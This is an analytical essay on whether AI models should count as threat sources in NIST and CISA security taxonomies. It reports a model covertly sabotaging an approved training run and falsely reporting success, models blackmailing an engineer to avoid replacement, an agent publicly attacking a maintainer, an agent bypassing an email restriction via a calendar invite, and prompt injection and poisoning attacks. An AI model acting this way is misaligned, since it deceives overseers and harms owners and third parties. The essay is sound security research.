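# The AI model itself as a threat source in security taxonomies for AI agents

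## What a threat source is, and how an agent can do harm without an attacker

A threat taxonomy is a categorised list of things that can harm a computer system. Security agencies and standards bodies publish these lists, and organisations use them to decide what to guard against and what to record when something goes wrong. The older lists cover attackers, careless staff, failing equipment and bad weather. AI agents are programs that choose actions and carry them out on someone's behalf. The lists may need another entry for the AI model inside an agent, because the model can take a harmful action even when nobody has attacked it and no part of it has broken.

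### Sources, events and weaknesses

Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes harm as a fixed sequence in which a threat source initiates a threat event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and an adverse impact results. The threat source is whatever starts the harmful event. The vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that lets the event happen or makes it worse. Risk combines the likelihood of the event with the size of the harm.

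A burglary has the same parts. The thief is the source, the unlocked door is the vulnerability and the theft is the event. The risk depends on how many thieves are in the area and what the house contains. The thief and the door need separate entries because either can change without the other. If the householder fits a new lock, the thief can still try a window, and if the police arrest the thief, another can still use the unlocked door. Because different people handle the two remedies, a record that listed only the door would leave out the information the police need.

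One event can also have several possible sources. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attacker, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. How an assessor estimates the likelihood depends on the source. NIST bases the estimate on intent, capability and choice of target for an adversary, and on past frequency and other evidence for any other source.

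Something can therefore be a threat source without intending harm. NIST's online glossary collects several official definitions of *threat source*. The plainest covers malicious people as well as unintended situations such as natural disasters, technical failures or human error. Another covers any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, which is close to the guide's definition of a threat in general. None of the definitions mentions AI models, but the broader ones could include them. Listing a model as a threat source implies nothing about its mind.

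### What an agent is

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools for taking a range of discretionary actions. People may supervise it closely or hardly at all. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, the software runs in a loop. It prompts the model, reads the output, runs whatever tool the output calls for, and puts the result into the next prompt. An agent asked to arrange a meeting might call a calendar tool to get a list of free hours, then call it again to create an invitation.

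In an ordinary program, the programmer specifies in advance which action follows which, but in an agent, the model chooses the next action while the task is running. The person who deploys the agent decides which tools it gets and what each tool may access, but not the order in which it uses them.

### Three routes to a harmful action

Hostile input is the best-documented route to harm. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text through the same channel, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, therefore treats the flow of data and the flow of commands as one thing. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read during its task. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model built into an email program.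 The model reads a malicious email that contains instructions to forward private messages to the attacker. The email could also contain instructions to send copies of itself to every contact, so that the attack spreads like a worm. The attacker here is a third party, and the victim is often the agent's own user.

An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the data the model learns from. The attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a chosen signal. In an image classifier, the signal might be a small square of white pixels that makes the model give whatever label the attacker chose. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can change them directly, without poisoning the data.

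Neither route troubles a conventional taxonomy. The attacker is the source, and the model's openness to manipulation is the vulnerability.

The remaining way an agent can do harm is through an uncompromised model, meaning one that no attacker has tampered with in training or through its inputs. NIST names two forms of this in its 2026 request, specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. An uncompromised model can also do harm simply by making a mistake.

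An agent can do harm through plain error. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in a filing to NIST. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. Security researchers often allow for such mistakes. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes agents that are "benign but fallible", and the permission survey classifies ten of its 21 systems under the same phrase. Both works also apply the phrase to agents misled by hostile input, so the ten systems are weak evidence that designers have considered error on its own. Another six of the 21 have no threat model.

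In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. Krakovna and colleagues blame the badly specified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. They also anticipate a security version of the problem. Someone who sets an agent to optimise road traffic may unthinkingly assume that the routing system has no security holes, and a capable enough agent could find one and exploit it.

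A model with a misaligned objective pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research agents. In the scenario, the agent had objected to its project's next training run, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced an approved file with one of the same shape filled with zeros, so that the training run finished normally but the intended change never took place. It then posted a summary that reported success, and disclosed the swap only when questioned directly. In 20 runs of the scenario, Gemini interfered without authorisation in 19 and concealed it in 11. Only one of the eleven other models concealed an intervention, and it did so once.

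Those rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and refined this one against models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 12 of the 20 runs the model's output mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the experiment does show that concealed sabotage can occur without an attacker.

Error, gaming and misalignment are easier to define than to tell apart in a real incident. Krakovna and colleagues place undesirable tricks on the same spectrum as welcome inventions, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 in Go, and concede that there is no objective test for telling them apart. Lynch and colleagues try to separate mistakes from the knowing pursuit of another goal by examining the alternatives open to the model, its written reasoning and its behaviour in similar runs, but they warn that written reasoning may not reflect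 the real cause of an action. A taxonomy can avoid much of this difficulty by listing the model as the threat source and leaving investigators to decide which of the three forms occurred.

*Owner-Harm* (2026) formalizes the simpler distinction between an agent that an attacker is steering and one that nobody is steering. It defines an agent's owner as whoever deploys the agent, grants it access and answers for its actions. Harm to the owner is "direct" when the agent is the proximate cause, and "indirect" when an adversary has manipulated the agent's policy, the rule by which it selects actions. The scheme counts only harm to the owner, though many of an agent's possible victims have no connection to the agent.

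### The calendar invitation

Anthropic's filing, dated 9 March 2026, contains a small hypothetical case that tests a taxonomy better than sabotage does. An agent without email access has a message to pass on. It finds that it can edit the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation and writes the message there, where the other person reads it.

The agent had permission to edit the calendar but not to use email, and it did not use email. According to Anthropic, the user wanted the task done but never meant to authorise this way of doing it. Whoever withheld email presumably wanted to keep the agent from writing to people, and did not consider that a calendar invitation can also carry a message. Yet every component worked. The calendar accepted a valid edit from a valid account, and the model found a way to do the task that nobody had spelled out, which is what people buy agents for. Anthropic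 observes that whether such a path is resourceful or unwelcome often depends on context that the agent cannot see.

Of the three forms, the case is closest to specification gaming, with the list of permissions serving as the specification. It fits poorly as a misaligned objective, because the agent was pursuing the user's own goal.

In NIST's terms, the event is the unauthorised message and the vulnerability is a calendar permission that also lets the agent send messages. The threat source is open to dispute. One could classify it as human error, because somebody granted too much permission. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* leans this way, since it traces the risk in general to agents that hold more authority than their tasks require. Krakovna and colleagues also lean this way when they place the fault in the specification. This view leads to sound practical advice, which is to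 narrow the permission.

But a conventional program that synchronises two calendars could hold the same permission for years and never send anyone a note. The permission became a channel only because a model was searching for one. If the deployer closes that channel, the model may find another, such as a shared document or a file name. That is a good reason to give the model its own entry as a threat source, while still recording the careless permission as the vulnerability.

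If the agent had instead read a web page where an attacker had hidden an instruction to pass the message on, the source would be the attacker. The calendar would still show the same edit from the same account, so, as with the dead server, the event alone is not enough to identify what started it.

### Harm that breaches nothing

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means ensuring timely and reliable access to it. A stolen password file is a loss of confidentiality, a forged bank balance is a loss of integrity, and a server outage is a loss of availability.

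The calendar edit is hard to classify as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the recipient was entitled to know what the message contained, nothing confidential escaped. The calendar remained available, since everyone could still open it. Integrity is arguable because the agent changed a record, and the statute covers "improper" changes. A lawyer could call the edit improper because of its purpose, or proper because the account had the right to make it.

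Anthropic argues more generally that such harms concern actions in the world, while the three properties describe the state of data. Its example of over-eager deletion supports this argument only weakly, because destroying emails that the user wanted to keep looks like an ordinary loss of integrity and availability. In a stronger example, an agent without access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget papers, offer letters and public information. Anthropic sees no technical breach of confidentiality, since the agent was allowed to read every document, but there is some room to disagree because the statute's definition of confidentiality includes means of protecting personal privacy.

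Lynch and colleagues describe a clearer case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to press for a reversal. By their account, this harmed the maintainer's reputation, but no secret leaked, no record was improperly changed and no system went down. NIST's guide lists damage to reputation and to individuals among the impacts of information security risk, but it defines that risk as arising from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Because no such loss caused the harm to the maintainer, it falls outside the definition.

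The type of harm and the type of source therefore vary independently. Gemini's zero-filled file was an improper modification under any reading, even though no attacker was involved. The attack on the maintainer breached none of the three properties.

### Four questions for any taxonomy

Whether a security document covers harm from an uncompromised model depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Is the model named as a source? A document can discuss model misbehaviour at length and still enter it only as a weakness for others to exploit.
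2. Must there be an attacker? Lists that include accidents and equipment failures do not require one, so a model's behaviour may fit under them even where no entry names it.
3. Which harms count? A document could name the model, require no attacker, and still miss the calendar invitation because it counts only losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
4. What may or must an agency then do? An agency may have the power to publish advice, collect reports, investigate or give orders, and it may have a duty to do some of these. The matters it is empowered or instructed to deal with make up its remit, and an event that the document's definitions leave out may give it no occasion to act.

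## NIST's general table of threat sources, and whether an agent counts as an insider

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* contains a table of threat sources that predates AI agents. NIST published the current revision in September 2012 to replace one from 2002. The guide offers the table as a starting point for assessing any information system, so it is a fair test of whether existing categories can cover an uncompromised model.

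| Type of source | What it covers | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals (outsiders or insiders), groups, organisations and nation-states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its data and computer systems | Capability, intent, targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes that users and administrators make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, software, or controls such as cooling, through ageing, exhausted resources or other conditions outside the expected range | Range of effects |
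| Environmental | Disasters, unusual natural events, and failures of outside infrastructure such as the power grid | Range of effects |

Each rating has five levels, from very low to very high. Capability covers an adversary's expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what the adversary wants and how much it cares about staying hidden. Targeting ranges from attackers with no particular victim in mind to those who study one organisation and pursue it persistently. For the other three types, the assessor rates only how much of the organisation's computing the error, accident or act of nature would affect.

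No row in NIST's table of threat sources names an AI model, though the structural row includes software. Three of the four rows cover sources that do not require an attacker. As in the rest of the guide, a harm counts only if it follows from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST issues guides of this kind as recommendations, which federal agencies must follow only where another federal standard or policy makes them mandatory. It also presents the table as an example for organisations to adapt, so an agency may add a row for AI models but has no duty to do so.

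### Scoring a deleted backup twice

Suppose a company gives an agent control of its cloud storage account and tells it to cut the monthly bill. The agent finds that old backups cost more than anything else and that nobody has opened them for months, so it deletes them and reports the saving. No attacker is involved. The event is the deletion, and the vulnerability is a permission to delete backups without a second person's approval. The main harm comes later, when a disk fails and the company has nothing to restore from.

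An assessor who considers this event before deployment has to choose a row, because NIST provides one worksheet for adversarial risks and another for all others. On both, the assessor estimates how likely the event is and how likely it is to cause harm if it happens, combines the two into an overall likelihood, and considers that together with the size of the harm. The worksheets differ in the evidence used to estimate how likely the event is.

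If the assessor treats the agent as an adversary, its capability is at least moderate, since it holds valid credentials and can operate every storage tool. Its targeting looks high, because it surveys one company's account and singles out particular files. Intent is harder to rate, and an assessor could defend a rating at either end of the scale. Even the lowest step describes an adversary who seeks to usurp, disrupt or deface the organisation's resources, and this agent was trying to lower a bill. The deletion resembles the "high" step in its result, because an adversary at that step seeks to impede critical parts of a core business function. But such an adversary is also very concerned about avoiding detection, and the agent announced what it had done.

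NIST has no formula for turning these ratings into a likelihood, but it says an adversary may be expected to hold back if it lacks the capability for the attack, does not expect the attack to work, or is not targeting this organisation. None of these reasons applies to the agent, which has permission to delete the backups, would lower the bill by doing so, and works on no other account. The assessor might therefore rate the likelihood of deletion as high.

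If the assessor instead treats the agent as failing software, they no longer rate its capability, intent and targeting. The range of effects is perhaps moderate, because the backups are a significant share of the company's data and some of them are critical. The assessor rates likelihood by estimating how often the failure occurs. On NIST's scale, "moderate" means one to ten times a year, and "low" means less than once a year but more than once in ten years. If the agent has worked for three months without deleting a backup, the assessor may well choose "low".

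Three months without a deletion is weak evidence, however. If deletions occurred independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three months would be e^(−λ/4). At four deletions a year, which is well inside the moderate band, that chance is 37 per cent.

Suppose also that the company has a moderate chance of needing the backups, and that losing them would do it a high level of harm. NIST's sample lookup tables then give these results:

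| Step | Agent as adversary | Agent as failing software |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for likelihood | Capability, intent and targeting | Past frequency or test data |
| Likelihood of deletion | High | Low |
| Likelihood that deletion does harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Overall likelihood | Moderate | Low |
| Impact | High | High |
| Risk | Moderate | Low |

The same agent with the same permission gets a different risk rating because the assessor chose a different row.

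The methods differ further once the company responds. Suppose it blocks the agent from deleting backups. If the assessor treats the agent as failing software, the company has removed a known fault, and the assessor can lower the likelihood. If the assessor treats it as an adversary, NIST has the assessor allow for threat shifting, in which an adversary reacts to a safeguard by changing its timing, target, resources or method. An agent that still has orders to cut the bill might shorten the period for which the system keeps new backups, or move backups to cheap storage that takes days to read. Under the adversarial method, the assessor looks for such moves, which a count of past deletions would not reveal.

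One advantage of counting is that the company could run the agent a thousand times on a copy of the account and count the deletions, since NIST accepts empirical data as well as history. It could never run such a test on a foreign intelligence service. But the count would hold only for that model and those instructions, and adding "keep the backups" to the instructions might change it completely.

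### Why "accidental" fits badly

The accidental row doesn't fit the agent, even though nobody at the company wanted to lose the backups. NIST defines accidental sources as erroneous actions by individuals in the course of their everyday responsibilities, and its only examples are users and administrators. The guide's introduction lists "human/machine errors" among the threats to information systems, but the accidental row covers only human errors.

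As with the calendar invitation, an assessor could keep to the definition by blaming whoever granted the permission. NIST's sample events include an administrator who mistakenly gives a user exceptional privileges. But letting the agent delete backups may have been reasonable, because an agent that cannot delete anything will struggle to cut a storage bill.

The word "erroneous" also doesn't fit everything an agent might do. If the agent mistook the backups for duplicate files, it made an error in the ordinary sense, and NIST would need only to extend "individuals" to include agents. But if it correctly identified the files as backups and deleted them because they were expensive, it made no such error. A clerk who deletes the wrong folder will usually try to restore it on noticing, whereas this agent would probably delete the backups again if given the same instructions and a fresh account.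 Extending "individuals" to include agents would therefore still leave specification gaming and misaligned objectives outside the row.

The structural row, by contrast, covers software but only when it fails. NIST's examples suggest a narrow meaning of failure. Its sample events without an adversary include floods, disk errors, unreadable displays and the introduction of flaws into software products, but none in which working software selects a harmful action. One could argue for a broader meaning, in which any program that destroys what its owner needs has failed.

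### Whether intent needs a mind

The adversarial row best covers an agent that finds a way around safeguards, but to use it the assessor must rate intent, a word that many people would not apply to software. There is still a case for rating a model's intent.

1. Assessors use intent to make predictions. In NIST's method, it helps them judge whether a source will start an event and which events deserve attention.
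2. They infer intent from conduct. The steps on NIST's scale differ in what the adversary goes after, how much disruption it will cause and how hard it tries to stay hidden.
3. A model can show the same conduct. It can keep working towards one outcome by different routes as obstacles appear, and it can conceal what it has done.
4. When a model behaves this way, the outcome it is working towards predicts its next move better than a count of its past moves does.
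5. An assessor can therefore rate a model's intent without deciding whether the model has a mind.

Assessors can use the scale without locating a mind, even if its words, such as "seeks" and "concerned", describe mental states. NIST also lists organisations and nation-states as adversaries, and an assessor can rate a state's intent without finding the official who holds it. States consist of people with minds, so this comparison does not prove that a mindless thing can have intent, but the argument does not depend on that.

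Another objection is that the argument would also apply to a thermostat, which persistently steers a room towards 20 degrees, though nobody would rate its intent. But a thermostat has only one means of heating the room. If someone unplugs the heater, it will not look for another source of warmth, whereas the agent in the storage account can use retention periods when it loses the power to delete. This is a difference of degree, and no obvious point on the range marks where intent begins. Assessors can still rate an agent's intent, since a capable agent is far from a thermostat and the scale is itself a matter of degree.

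A more damaging objection is that even if persistent steering counts as intent, the storage agent does not have the kind of intent that the scale measures. NIST's adversaries seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on its systems, whereas the agent was steering towards a smaller bill and the harm was a side effect. A ransomware gang also wants money more than disruption, but it gets paid because its victim cannot work without the files. The agent gains nothing from the company's need for its backups, and would have deleted files the company did not need just as readily.

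The objection does not apply to every model. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped a file to thwart the project lead's decision and hid the swap with a false report. This fits the "moderate" step fairly well, where the adversary seeks to modify specific critical information and wants to avoid detection.

Intent in NIST's sense requires behaviour directed against the organisation, but not a mind. A model that sabotages its owner's project can therefore fit in the adversarial row of NIST's table, but an agent that deletes backups to save money does not properly fit in any row.

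### The insider comparison

Security staff already have a category for harm from people with authorised access. NIST splits these people between two rows, listing hostile insiders as adversarial sources and careless users as accidental ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) groups them together. Its *Insider Threats 101* (2024) defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to harm an organisation by using authorised access to it or special understanding of it, whether through malicious, complacent or unintentional acts.

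Under that definition, an assessor would not have to settle the dispute over intent, because the category applies either way. The definition also fits the storage agent, which did all its damage with access that the company had given it. But CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as "any person" who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, so an agent does not qualify, however much access it has.

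CISA has since updated its guide for organisations that run insider threat programmes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, which makes AI a tool of the threat. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, chief information security officer of the identity-management company SailPoint, goes further and counts AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and vendors. SecureWorld notes that CISA's guide does not explicitly go this far. Booth's reason is that when someone or something uses valid credentials, a defender can hardly tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

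The Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, developed the comparison in its answer to NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, uses the term "synthetic insider threat" for an agent that pursues misaligned objectives through access its owner legitimately granted. Conventional defences would miss such an agent because its valid access does not trigger defences against intruders, it has no social life in which colleagues might notice a change, and it can gather data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted.

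Mallah gives the most weight to an agent's understanding of how an organisation works. The agent needs this understanding to do complex tasks there, but it would also let the agent work out how the organisation monitors it and keep its behaviour below the level that triggers an alert. Mallah considers both uses the same capability, so a developer could not simply remove it and keep a useful agent.

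This is a good argument about capability, but it does not establish how likely the behaviour is. An experienced accountant also knows how to get a false invoice past the auditors, but most never try. An agent also doesn't have to be invisible, because its owner can log every tool call, which is far more than most employers record about their staff. Mallah recommends such logs and reports that consumer products largely lack them, so agents are invisible partly because of how companies currently deploy them.

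Ordinary security tests look for a forbidden action or a successful attack, and a synthetic insider may produce neither, so Mallah advises evaluators to watch an agent over a long period for warning signs. These signs include gathering more data or credentials than its tasks need, shaping what its human overseers see, trying to leave something behind that would survive a shutdown, and deliberately underperforming when a test seems likely. Mallah wants some of this observation to be covert, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends.

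*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar category, the "agentic insider threat", and criticises existing taxonomies for misclassifying threats that have no external adversary. According to the paper, the most dangerous human insiders are loyal people who have absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The storage agent fits that description better than that of a spy, because it has come to value thrift over the ability to recover.

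The survey also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider, but this is true only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in evaluation and diverges later. An agent that a test exposes, as the simulated laboratory exposed Gemini, is still misaligned. Mallah's covert observation makes sense only if some misaligned agents can be caught, and the laboratory result is evidence that some can.

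### Where the comparison breaks down

Employers can examine a person's record before granting access. NIST's guide lists the number and vetting of people with access among the conditions that can make harm more or less likely. A model has no employment history or criminal record, so a company that deploys one relies on the developer's tests or its own. One advantage of tests over background checks is that an evaluator can put the same model through the same temptation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a job applicant. Their weakness, which worries Mallah, is that a model may recognise the test.

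A company may also run many copies of one model. Unlike human insiders, who have different histories and temperaments, the copies share whatever tendency caused one of them to misbehave. Mallah therefore warns that the total risk of a large deployment may be orders of magnitude greater than the risk from one agent. NIST's guide describes a similar case, the "pervasive disk error", in which several disks fail because the organisation bought them at the same time from the same supplier. An assessor could likewise treat copies of a model as one source with many chances to do harm.

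The remaining difference between an agent and a human insider is motive. *Insider Threat*, a briefing from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), cites a report on known American spies, which found that a quarter had been through a life crisis and 80 per cent had shown behaviour that raised security concerns. Insider programmes look for such signs. An agent has no debts or divorce for a manager to notice, and the prospect of prison will not deter it. Anything in a model that works like a motive must come from its training, its instructions or its current situation.

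### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic tested that possibility in 2025 in *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*. The idea came from an earlier test of its model Claude Opus 4. Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment* that researchers gave the model access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement.

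The larger study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers, according to Fortune (2025). In one version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Its emails then revealed that a company executive was about to wipe it and that the new management's priorities conflicted with that goal. The model also had compromising information about the executive, but nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

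VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent among the leading models when they faced both pressures. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to a person's death. In versions without any threat to the model or its goal, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception, so the threats had worked like a motive.

The most common objection is that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic partly accepts this and, according to Fortune, emphasised that the tests limited the models' options to force a choice. Employees rarely learn of their dismissal and receive proof of their manager's affair in the same batch of emails, with no reasonable way to respond. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The experiment does establish that models from several developers could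 use legitimate access against the organisation without an attacker's help. That is enough to include the model in a list of possible threat sources, but an assessor who has to enter a likelihood needs more evidence.

### What retraining changed

Later work at Anthropic develops the objection. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character in such a story might. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so when it faced an unfamiliar kind of task, it fell back on what it had learned from its general training text, which probably included much science fiction.

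One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a fictional cancer research project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the new name detached the model from the character its safety training had shaped. The result also weakens the case for rating a model's intent, since a rating helps predict behavior only if the intent is stable.

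The models' behavior should not be dismissed as role-play. An agent that sends a threatening email because its situation resembles a thriller has still made a threat, and affairs and layoffs also happen in real offices. The role-play explanation does suggest a remedy, which is to change what the model has learned about how an AI should act.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several versions of this on Claude Sonnet 4, using tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down a very similar temptation. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

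A quite different set of examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, matched the results of a collection 28 times its size that imitated the tests. The model trained on this smaller set also did better on a broader check for misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent using documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well.

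Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. This change counts against treating blackmail as a fixed property of AI models. It also limits the use of past frequency in a risk assessment, because a figure measured on one version of a model may be badly wrong for the next.

The perfect scores do not rule out other insider behaviour. Anthropic concedes that its checks cannot exclude the possibility of a model taking catastrophic action on its own. The results also cover only Claude models, and Gemini's file swap occurred in a different scenario a year after the blackmail study. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained two released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations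 very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. A company that vetted its agents with the blackmail test would have rated the two models about the same.

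## NIST's AI security documents of 2024 and 2025

NIST's general table of threat sources dates from 2012 and, unsurprisingly, does not include AI agents. Between July 2024 and March 2025, NIST issued four documents specifically about AI, covering attacks on machine learning, deliberate misuse, secure development and the risks of generative AI. In its March 2026 filing, Anthropic argued that none of them covers an agent that does harm while acting within its permissions, when nobody has attacked or misused it. Whether that is right depends on the scope NIST set for each document and on what its general AI guidance already covers.

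### Attacks, misuse and secure development

Vassilev and colleagues catalogue attacks on AI systems in AI 100-2e2025. They acknowledge in its summary that design and implementation flaws can make an AI system fail even when nobody is attacking it, for instance by making it inaccurate. But they write that such flaws are "not within the scope of the literature on AML", or of their own list. AML is adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data.

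The catalogue's index has an entry for "Misaligned Outputs", but it concerns an attacker who uses hidden instructions to steer a system's output towards the attacker's aims. The section on agents likewise describes them as targets that an attacker could hijack to run code or steal data. Vassilev and colleagues also discuss the unwanted tendencies that a model picks up from its training data. Developers use further training to curb them, and an attacker may try to bring them back. In the terms of NIST's older guide, the tendency is a vulnerability and the attacker is the threat source.

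In their closing discussion, Vassilev and colleagues say it is critical to find out whether there are other security considerations outside both adversarial machine learning and ordinary cybersecurity.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), issued as a second draft in 2025 by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, addresses deliberate misuse. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which developers can build many products, and a dual-use one is also good at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety. According to a footnote, the document "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". The threat source is therefore a person, such as someone who uses a model to develop a weapon or break into computers.

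In another footnote, the institute takes its definition of a dual-use model from a 2023 executive order, which gives three examples of dangerous tasks: helping people to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The order does not specify whether a person or the model would evade control. The institute wrote appendices applying its advice to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse, but none on evasion of control.

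*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which NIST numbers SP 800-218A, covers the design, training and evaluation of models, but "deployment and operation of AI systems with AI models are out of scope". It therefore doesn't cover actions an agent takes in operation, such as deleting backups or editing calendars.

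This boundary does not explain every omission. Booth and colleagues cover training, during which a model can acquire a misaligned objective, but they restrict themselves there to cybersecurity risk. Their examples of threats include poisoned training data, adversarial prompts and theft of a model's parameters. They also list misconfigured data pipelines, which need no attacker, but not a model's own goals.

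One of their recommendations is to store reward models, which score a model's output during training, separately from the model and its data, so that an intruder would find it harder to tamper with the scores. This would not have helped the researchers whose robot arm flipped a Lego block, because they had specified the wrong reward themselves. Other advice, such as checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a human involved, would help whatever the source of the harm.

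### The words NIST removed

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) adapts the general AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, to models that produce text, images and other content. It is much broader in scope than the other documents. NIST sets out to define "risks that are novel to or exacerbated by the use of GAI" (generative AI) and sorts them into twelve categories.

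NIST's April 2024 draft of this profile included a category called "Human-AI Configuration", which covered the ways people and AI systems work together. NIST listed "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" among the possible results. It explained that developers or users could accidentally give a system the wrong goals or rewards, so that the model would not operate as intended. It also cited an experiment in which standard safety techniques failed to correct a model that researchers had taught to deceive.

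The final text of July 2024 keeps the category but limits it to effects on people, who may treat the system as if it were human, avoid it without good reason, trust it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. The descriptions of the twelve risks no longer mention misaligned or mis-specified goals.

The lost wording gave fairly weak support for treating an AI model as a threat source. NIST had attributed wrong goals to mistakes by developers and users, making human error the source. In its example of a deceptive model, researchers had taught the model to deceive, and NIST also warned that adversaries might prompt a model to do so. An assessor could have read the whole draft without concluding that an uncompromised model can be a threat source.

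In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), submitted on 1 June, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, asked NIST to add a separate misalignment category. It would have covered any case in which a system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations, which is broad enough to include the calendar invitation. MIRI had noticed the draft's existing wording under "Human-AI Configuration" but argued that misalignment "deserves its own category". Eight weeks later, NIST published the final text without the proposed category or the draft's wording.

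NIST did not explain the deletion in the final text, but it added a sentence limiting the profile to risks with existing evidence and setting aside "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". NIST does not mention misalignment there, and a lack of evidence would be a poor reason for removing mis-specified goals, since Krakovna and colleagues had published examples of them four years earlier. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, reported the agency's preference for risks supported by evidence and a complaint that NIST had ignored requests for a category on work and the labour market, but did not explain the deletion either.

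The final text omits the draft's most direct reference to a model with the wrong goal, but it is stronger than the draft in one respect. In a new passage on sources of risk, NIST states in general terms that risks may come from the design, training or operation of "the GAI model itself", although it adds that many originate in human behaviour.

### Anthropic's claim of a consistent gap

Anthropic grants that each boundary was reasonable on its own, because attacks, misuse and secure development are distinct problems. It objects to the combined result because, in its view, NIST drew every boundary on the assumption that harm comes either from an outside adversary or from a person deliberately misusing the system. That assumption worked for traditional software, which does not pursue objectives, but it leaves out agents that do. Anthropic extends the argument to NIST's incident response guide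 and the statutory definition of an incident behind it.

Anthropic describes the scope of all four documents correctly, but its statement that NIST dropped the language on misalignment and deception "entirely" from the generative AI profile needs qualifying. NIST did drop misaligned goals from the risk descriptions, but some concern with deception remains under "confabulation", its term for confidently stated falsehoods. There NIST warns that a model could deceive people by claiming to be human, and calls the extent to which models can deceive people an emerging area of study.

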